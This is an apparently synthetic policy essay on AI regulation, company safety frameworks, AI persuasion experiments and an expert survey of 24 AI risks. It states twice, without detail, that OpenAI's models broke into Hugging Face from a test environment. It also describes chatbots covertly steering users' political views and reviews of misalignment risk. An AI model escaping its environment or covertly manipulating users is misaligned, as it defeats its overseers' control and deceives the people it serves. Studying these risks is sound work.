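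Although these harms can be observed, that does not mean they are well measured. The California analysis cites MIT Media Lab research in which about 12% of users turned to companion chatbots out of loneliness and 14% for mental health or personal issues. These figures suggest how many users may be vulnerable, but not how many are harmed. Conversation logs can record what a chatbot told someone before a death, which is better evidence than timing alone, but they don't reveal how often such conversations occur or how often a chatbot helps someone through a crisis.

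There is even less evidence that the laws reduce harm. Colorado's first law never applied, its second has not started, and the EU's high-risk duties are at least a year away. SB 243 has been in force for eleven months, but operators' annual reports do not begin until July 2027, according to the National Law Review. The reports will include how often operators referred users to crisis services. More referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that detection has improved, so researchers would also need to know what happened to the users who were referred.

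### The burden on deployers

The most persistent objection to these laws is that they affect too many organisations. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that Colorado's law has no exemption for small businesses and also applies to nonprofits. California's new privacy rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, generally apply only to companies that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. They also cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making, while Colorado's law includes tools that assist it.

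Exempting small firms reduces their burden but also removes protection. A tenant wrongly rejected by a small landlord is as badly off as one wrongly rejected by a large company. A cheaper solution may be to have a tool's vendor assess it for bias once. As a hypothetical example, if 2,000 small firms bought the same screening tool and each spent $3,000 assessing it, the total would be $6 million, while the vendor could do a thorough assessment for about $200,000. The vendor cannot foresee every customer's applicants, but its results would give each customer a starting point. SB 26-189 requires developers to give deployers instructions and describe known limitations, but it does not require developers to look for further limitations.

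Another complaint is that firms do not yet know what they must do. The attorney general published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and must adopt the final ones by 1 January, the day the law takes effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve more months. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replies that this promise does not bind future decisions. He also notes that the department has published no quantitative estimate of the costs.

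The Chamber's main legal objection is to the draft rules' presumption that a tool materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output about the person and the decision matched it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter may reach the same conclusion independently. That is a fair criticism of the presumption as a test of cause. But without it, an employer could almost always say that a human had decided, and the applicant would have no evidence to the contrary. The draft lets employers rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information. An employer that cannot do so owes a notice and possibly a second review, which is a modest burden even if the presumption is occasionally wrong.

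Crenshaw also says that naming every source of personal data, including those used by a vendor's own suppliers, is infeasible, and proposes disclosing only categories such as "public records". Tracing a long chain of data brokers could cost a small firm more than the decision is worth. However, an applicant rejected because of someone else's criminal record needs to know which database contains the error. As a compromise, the law could require disclosure of the direct supplier's name, which Crenshaw suggests if the state insists on names, and make that supplier trace the rest.

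Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay told the department that deployers could use several provisions to evade responsibility. The law already reduces duplication by letting lenders meet the law's notice requirements with a notice they must send under federal credit law, if that notice contains the required information.

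Industry regarded Colorado's impact assessments as a burden, and supporters expected them to prevent discrimination. The state repealed the requirement before either side could collect evidence, so it is unclear whether the assessments would have been useful. Colorado could have required them only from large employers and vendors for a trial period and then compared the results.

### Harm before use and harm beyond compensation

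A law triggered by use does not cover a model that causes harm before anyone uses it for a regulated purpose. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment in July 2026, no job applicant, AI companion or high-risk product was involved. Colorado's definition of a developer excludes companies that build tools only for internal purposes, and the AI Act's rules for systems generally do not cover research and testing before a product reaches the market. The systemic-risk rules and SB 53 can apply at that stage because they regulate models and their developers.

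Compensation also works badly for very large harms. In the invented example at the start, model testing cost $200 million a year and prevented $300 million of expected harm from a $1 trillion disaster. A company worth $100 billion could pay at most a tenth of the damages, so the testing would save it at most $30 million a year. The company would have no financial reason to spend $200 million on testing, even if every victim were certain to win in court.

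In response to the worry that present-day fixes will not scale, Kasirzadeh points to aviation, where early inspections developed into strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. This was possible because after each crash there were still investigators and time to change the rules. An extinction would leave neither, and even a survivable catastrophe might do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. Kasirzadeh also proposes confidential reporting of near misses, which could let regulators learn from failures that stopped short of disaster but would not help if the first serious failure came without warning.

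Some everyday harms are irreversible too. Damages cannot bring back a child who has died, and deleting a fake nude from one website does not remove the copies elsewhere. This is a reason for California to require a suicide protocol before anyone is hurt, and for the EU to ban nudification apps instead of relying on victims to sue. Legislators can learn what to prevent from past cases of these harms and set rules that apply before the next one.

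## Which risks AI companies track in their own safety frameworks

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of what it contains. Company frameworks came before SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for all three laws. The risks that companies chose to track have therefore influenced the law as well as their own releases.

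### Three frameworks compared

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's is the oldest, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said it was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A "misaligned" model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
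|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Harm that counts | "Severe": death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Catastrophic": the most severe harms, such as existential threats; no number | "Severe": no number |
| Tracked risks | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
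| When a model reaches a tier | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, which stops until OpenAI has specified them | Planned safeguards and public risk reports; a commitment to delay only under certain conditions | Internal approval of the remaining risk before release, and suitable security |

OpenAI's threshold is far higher than the state laws' thresholds. An attack that killed 500 people would cause ten times the deaths in SB 53's casualty threshold but fall below OpenAI's, unless it also did enormous economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and addresses SB 53's definition in a separate document. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar document, which explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. A company can therefore have legal duties concerning a risk that its main framework leaves out.

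The lists differ most on cyberattacks and manipulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a tier for models that could break into well-defended networks by themselves. Anthropic would have to handle that danger through its other policies, unless the model also crossed one of its four thresholds. Only Google DeepMind tracks manipulation.

OpenAI's High tier for biology and chemistry covers a model that gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards in place, such as training it to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its users. A model at the Critical tier, such as one that enables an expert to develop a dangerous new pathogen, needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

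Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each of its critical levels. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess it more closely and draw up a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, they must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must agree before release. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, including smaller chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes these levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

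### OpenAI's criteria applied to persuasion

Persuasion used to be one of OpenAI's tracked categories. As Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, so a high score for persuasion could have blocked a release. In April 2025 the company removed the category. It now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
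2. **Measurable:** tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** a plausible scenario reaches the threshold for severe harm.
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost, or with those perpetrators, using older tools such as those of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

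OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria but did not say which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems needed societal solutions. It still prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and investigates influence operations.

Persuasion meets the first criterion, but only through a long chain of events. A political group could use chatbots to win a close election, and the government it formed could then start a war or wreck the economy. This path is much less direct than the one from a new pathogen to an outbreak.

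Researchers can measure how persuasive a model is by recording people's opinions before and after a conversation with it and comparing the change with that in a control group. But the potential for severe harm also depends on how many people would have such a conversation outside a study, which this method does not measure.

Severity is the biggest obstacle, because OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. If manipulation changed an election result without causing violence or economic loss, the harm would count as zero. A definition that included damage to democratic institutions could lead to the opposite conclusion.

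Persuasion is more plausibly net new. Propaganda is ancient, but in 2021 a campaign needed a huge number of canvassers to hold individual conversations with millions of voters. The last criterion is harder to meet, since people usually change their opinions gradually and can change them back. An election result is an exception, because it normally stands even if voters later regret it.

A risk has to meet all five criteria, so OpenAI's decision is consistent with its own rules. However, the company also had a less drastic option, because the same framework introduced "Research Categories" for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks into this group, for which it promised to develop threat models and tests, but left persuasion out.

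Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework. A model reaches the level for this risk if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale as a result. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and advises against very costly security measures, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Google DeepMind used these considerations to choose lighter safeguards, whereas OpenAI's fifth criterion uses similar ones to exclude a risk altogether. The EU's Code also covers harmful manipulation.

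### What later experiments measured

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

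The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

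These results support Google DeepMind's decision to track manipulation. They show that researchers can measure persuasive ability and that AI now exceeds skilled humans at it, at least in text. They also strengthen the case that the risk is net new. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a million typical ten-minute conversations would cost about £23 million in pay. A campaign could almost certainly run as many AI conversations for much less. Google DeepMind (2026) has designed a similar test, which also measures how often a model attempts manipulation.

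The follow-up results are more favourable to OpenAI. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Most of the change was temporary, but persuading voters the day before an election does not require a lasting effect.

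All these participants had agreed to talk with a persuader. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to influence people during ordinary use. They cite a May 2025 incident in which the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations.

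The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states. After four weeks of normal use, they gave some participants a version that covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the normal chatbot for eight more weeks, and some then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

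| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of users in the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics, but the share still reached only 60%. Low exposure does not fully explain the small effect, however. If the covert chatbot affected only the users who saw a mention, its average effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the open conversation's effect. The covert chatbot was also supposed to raise the subject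 only in passing, and at most once per session.

The covert result supports OpenAI's choice, since it suggests that secretly steering an everyday assistant changes few minds. The open conversation result shows how much a model can influence people who engage with it, which supports Google DeepMind's choice. The risk therefore depends on whether someone can get large numbers of people into long conversations with a model. Political campaigns already text voters, so they might be able to draw some voters into such conversations.

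Neither experiment tested a complete path to severe harm. Velez and colleagues studied one policy on which many people had no firm opinion, and they paid participants to use the chatbot. Their interval also includes a covert effect of nearly 4 points, which could decide a close referendum if a popular chatbot steered all its users in the same direction.

### Emotional reliance and suicide risk

OpenAI's framework also has no category for harm to users' mental health, although the company said in April 2025 that it studied emotional well-being separately. In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, OpenAI announced that its standard tests for new models would also cover emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide. It already tested how models responded to conversations about suicide and self-harm.

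These harms meet some of OpenAI's five criteria more easily than persuasion does. The path from a chatbot's advice to a death can be short, and death is irremediable. Evaluators can also check how a model responds to someone who describes a suicide plan, which is much easier than testing for emotional dependence.

Whether the harm is severe enough depends on whether deaths from separate incidents can be added together. Unlike SB 53's definition, OpenAI's does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot with 500 million users contributed to one extra death a year for every 250,000 users. That would be 2,000 deaths a year, arguably enough to count as "thousands". OpenAI could still answer that the risk is not net new, because people have long found harmful advice online.

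These tests show that the company still pays attention to a harm its framework leaves out. But because the framework has no High or Critical tier for emotional reliance, it has no rule for how bad a test result must be to delay a release. California's companion chatbot law fills part of this gap by requiring a suicide protocol, but it does not set a standard for releasing a model.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

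A tier protects people only if the company acts when a model reaches that tier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". In practice, this meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

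Anthropic reasons that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused could no longer do research on the most advanced models.

The current policy commits Anthropic to a delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

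- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments. It must delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

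Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but does not promise to. A model that crossed only a threshold for biological weapons would not trigger either commitment. For such models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters against dangerous requests.

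The argument is reasonable when a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead. But if three companies have equally dangerous models, each can correctly claim that its release adds little risk, and all three may go ahead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic concludes that outside governance of all frontier developers would probably be best, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in November 2026.

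### METR's reviews

Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the decision to proceed relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, the board and a separate trust must also approve the report.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) broadly agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed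 publication of the review, but made no redactions.

METR had much wider access to non-public data for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. In October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

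### Short lists and who writes them

The main argument for a short list of risks is that a company can act on it. To delay a release, staff need to know what to test, which result is too dangerous and which safeguards would help. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. If every harm could block a release, evaluators would have less time for each one, and leaders might treat the limits as negotiable.

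Companies also track some risks that are hard to measure. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Google DeepMind tracks manipulation even though it says research on the severe risks is at an early stage. A company that excludes a risk because it is hard to measure should therefore explain why it tracks others with the same problem.

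The strongest criticism of these lists is that companies choose which risks to include, and a longer list can delay their own products. OpenAI's criteria offer a coherent explanation for dropping persuasion, so this incentive does not prove that the decision was commercial. But OpenAI also wrote those criteria, and Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about much the same capability.

A company's self-interest is a particular problem when the company itself might cause the harm. Google DeepMind defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", a term that fits people running a hostile campaign better than a company secretly steering its own users. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover misuse by insiders, including a company's chief executive, but only once models cross the threshold for automated research.

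Outside review helps more with assessing the listed risks than with deciding which risks to list. Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers whether a report contains enough information to assess the "identified risks". It doesn't specifically ask them to look for missing risks, though they are free to publish other concerns. Anthropic must also disclose its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, so outsiders can challenge those criteria.

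Companies could keep a short list of risks that can stop a release and a longer list of risks they have to investigate. OpenAI's Research Categories are already a list of the second kind. The experiments of 2026 are a good reason to add persuasion to it, since AI can be highly persuasive but nobody has shown how often that would lead to severe harm. OpenAI would then have to develop its threat models and tests for persuasion further and publish summaries where feasible, but it would not have to delay a model because of its persuasion score.

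## A survey that rated 24 AI risks on one scale

Each company framework tracks only three or four kinds of risk, and outsiders have few ways to check whether those are the right ones. One way is to ask many experts to rate a long list of risks on the same scale. Saeri and colleagues did this in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination and fraud to weapons and misaligned AI, and the experts considered the five years to September 2030.

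The survey's list of risks came from a catalogue kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which presented the first version, sorted 777 risks from 43 existing frameworks into 23 categories. The catalogue has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, in 24 categories. None of the original 43 frameworks covered all 23 categories, so a policymaker who relied on any one of them would have started with an incomplete list. The broadest covered 16, and the average was about seven. Only 12% mentioned competitive dynamics, the pressure to release unsafe systems to win a race, which the survey's experts later rated among the five most severe risks.

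### The Delphi method and the severity scale

The survey used the Delphi method, which collects expert opinion in several anonymous rounds:

1. In September 2025 the experts gave their ratings and, if they wished, their reasons.
2. In October they saw how the whole panel had answered, read other people's reasons without names, and could change their ratings.
3. In November they did the same with the October results. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

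Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues, and written reasons help show when people disagree only because they understood a question differently. The method does not force agreement, and the published probabilities are averages, so a figure of 21.5% could mean that everyone chose about 21.5%, or that half the panel chose 3% and half chose 40%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

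For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address those risks.

The scale defines each level for ten types of harm. Four of them are shown here.

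| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
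| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Democracy collapses worldwide, or authoritarian rule becomes locked in | Total surveillance by the state, or privacy lost worldwide |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to rate it by whichever harm had the highest level, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic because of financial losses alone, even if it was unlikely to kill anyone.

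### Different rankings, different priorities

Experts, on average, gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This category covers AI systems with abilities, such as deception, hacking or weapons development, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not the range of their opinions.

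With pragmatic mitigations, every risk became less severe on average, but none fell below a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralization, and inequality and unemployment.

The table compares seven prominent risks. The trade news site PPC Land supplied the 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information.

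| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 7 |
| Environmental harm | 3.44 or less | 17% | 12% | 5 |
| AI misalignment | 3.44 or less | About 17% | 9% | 8 |
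| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% | 6 |

Mean severity is calculated by numbering the levels of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), multiplying each number by the probability of that level, and adding the results. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic scores 2.55. The top five risks are within 0.05 points of each other, so their order means little. A regulator using this ranking would treat false information as about as urgent as weapons.

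The ranking also treats every step on the scale as equal, although each step multiplies the minimum financial loss by 100 or more. A risk certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm, even though the expected harm of the second is far greater.

Ranking by the chance of catastrophe avoids this problem. Weapons and dangerous capabilities stay at the top, which would favour security measures and testing before release. False information falls from fifth place to eighth at best, behind environmental harm, misalignment and governance failure, which PPC Land puts at 14%.

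A regulator looking for the largest improvement would consider competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities first. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, while the chance from environmental harm falls by less than a third. Prioritising competitive dynamics would favour rules that bind all developers, so that no company loses business by being careful. However, Saeri and colleagues warn that large reductions may partly reflect higher starting points, and may not mean that a risk is easier to reduce.

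Ranking the risks by the chance that remains after mitigation gives yet another set of priorities. Five risks stay above 10%, and three of them are environmental harm, power centralization, and inequality and unemployment. Model testing would do little about any of these three, and Saeri and colleagues suggest competition policy and labour protections for the economic ones.

These rankings don't show that any measure is proportionate, because the survey did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost. A regulator might reasonably start with a moderate risk that is cheap to fix.

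The panel also rated who should deal with each risk. For nearly all 24, it assigned high or primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated users and the public as the most vulnerable. The responsibility ratings support placing duties on developers even for everyday harms, which Colorado's law mostly leaves to the organisations that use the tools. Some panelists disagreed, including one who argued that deployers should be primarily responsible for privacy because they decide what data to collect and how long to keep it. Saeri and colleagues consider such disagreements largely a matter of values, which more data would not settle.

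### What a death is worth on the scale

The scale treats $100 billion in losses and 1 million deaths as equally severe at the catastrophic level, which works out to $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues did not propose this figure as the value of a life, and the same calculation gives very different results at other thresholds.

| Threshold | People | Money | Implied dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
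| Survey, catastrophic | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Survey, start of severe | 100 deaths | $100 million | $1 million |
| California's SB 53 | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion in property damage | $20 million |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million |

SB 53's figure is 200 times the survey's, and would be higher if the law counted only deaths. At SB 53's rate, 1 million deaths would correspond to a $20 trillion loss, and a $100 billion loss would correspond to 5,000 deaths. The survey's scale is also internally inconsistent, because at the rate implied by the start of its "severe" level, catastrophic losses would begin at $1 trillion rather than $100 billion.

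Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion after six experts tested the survey, partly because cybercrime already cost more than $10 billion each year. The change left a gap because severe losses end at $10 billion, so a panelist who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct level to choose.

The description of financial catastrophe does not match its number either. The scale calls this level "economic collapse", but its figure of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output. An expert who relied on the description would choose the top level much less often than one who relied on the number.

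### How money and politics reach the top level

Several panelists relied on the number. One calculated that if 1 million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their lost pay would reach the catastrophic level. The same panelist pointed out that this could happen while society as a whole was flourishing. The scale counts the engineers' losses but does not subtract anyone else's gains.

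Another panelist wrote that AI-assisted scams had already passed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year. The panelist apparently got this threshold by dividing $100 billion by the survey's five years. The scam losses come from a vast number of separate crimes, so SB 53's single-incident rule would exclude their total.

It is also unclear how much of a harm AI must cause for that harm to count. Criminals committed fraud and cyberattacks before they had AI, and some who now use it would have succeeded without it. A panelist who rated unequal performance across groups asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. In a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post about the survey, Vasco Grilo similarly asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. If they would hardly change, readers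 can learn little from them about how much risk AI adds.

Political and social harms are even harder to place on the scale. It puts a total surveillance state on the same level as 1 million deaths, and a privacy breach affecting just over 1 million people on the same level as 100 deaths. But it rates election interference as only "minor", the same level as non-fatal injuries.

The rule to use the highest level then combines all these routes. In an invented example, an expert thinks that a risk has a 2% chance of causing over 1 million deaths, a 12% chance of costing over $100 billion and a 3% chance of leading to authoritarian lock-in. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is:

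1 − (0.98 × 0.88 × 0.97) = 16%

Mass death contributes little to this alarming-looking result. If the financial threshold were $1 trillion and the expert put the chance of reaching it at 3%, the total would fall to about 8%, below the survey's 10% mark, even though the expert's view of the world had not changed.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% mark, which they chose only as a reference point. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an online summary of the results, goes further, arguing that under most established risk management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable and require action. That is convincing for a 10% chance of 1 million deaths, but much less so for a 10% chance that scams cost $20 billion a year. The survey would support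 firmer conclusions if respondents had estimated the probabilities of deaths, financial losses and political harm separately.

### The panel, the mitigations and the categories

The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. About 79% were from North America or Europe, and 68% were men. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. The researchers invited people from their own database, accepted nominations from participants and let experts nominate themselves. People worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey.

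Except in a question about their top concerns, the experts rated only risks in their own fields. This gives better-informed answers but makes the risks harder to compare, because a different group rated each one. Specialists may also be especially worried about their own subject. The groups varied in size, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, the order changed again. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, followed by power centralization, with 24%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been reacting to prominent risks outside their expertise, or to concerns that the scale did not capture.

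Saeri and colleagues described "pragmatic mitigations" only briefly because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of national income, would influence the answers. The panelists' comments show that they interpreted the term differently. For dangerous capabilities, one imagined controls on computing power and mandatory testing before release. For competitive dynamics, another imagined developers forming a shared insurance company and policing each other. The lower risk ratings under mitigation therefore show that experts expect reasonable efforts to help, but they cannot be used to estimate the effect of a particular law.

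The business-as-usual scenario also no longer matches the world exactly. The survey's last round ended in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. New laws may have lowered some of the probabilities, and experience of what AI agents can do may have raised others.

The categories overlap as well. An AI system that helps make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are mainly causes of other harms, so an expert might count the same disaster under several headings. One panelist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other dangers, such as autonomous weapons. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because other categories already covered its effects. Both approaches are reasonable, but they produce very different estimates.

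For this reason, adding the probabilities together would be a mistake. The figures for the five most severe risks add up to about 90%, but the survey did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. If several answers referred to the same event, that chance could be much closer to 21.5%.

### Why a 3% estimate does not conflict with 21.5%

Saeri and colleagues also cite the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. The survey's 21.5% estimate is for a different event, a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, whereas the survey's catastrophic level starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion. An expert could consistently believe that a very costly cyberattack is fairly likely by 2030 and that extinction is unlikely even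 by 2100.

The tournament's figure also covers a longer period, lasting until the end of the century. This gives more time for something to go wrong, so it should make the figure higher rather than lower.

Other tournament estimates allow a closer comparison because they also run to 2030. According to Saeri and colleagues, they range from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe, with a threshold of about 800 million deaths. Even the highest is about a sixtieth of the survey's 21.5%. The estimates still don't contradict each other, because most events that kill at least 1 million people would not kill 800 million.

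However, the definitions may not explain the whole gap. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the most accurate forecasters do. They also say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, but the Metaculus question they cite has a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Researchers would have to ask both groups about the same harm over the same period to find out how much of the gap comes from the people rather than the definitions.

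## What public research bodies choose to study

Experts can rate only the risks they know about, and much of what they know comes from research that governments pay for. A government that sets up a research body has to decide which harms the body will study. That decision affects later policy, because officials can more easily justify acting against a harm that researchers have already measured.

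The International AI Safety Report, which reviews the science for governments, has narrowed its scope since the start of 2025. So has Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable models.

### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

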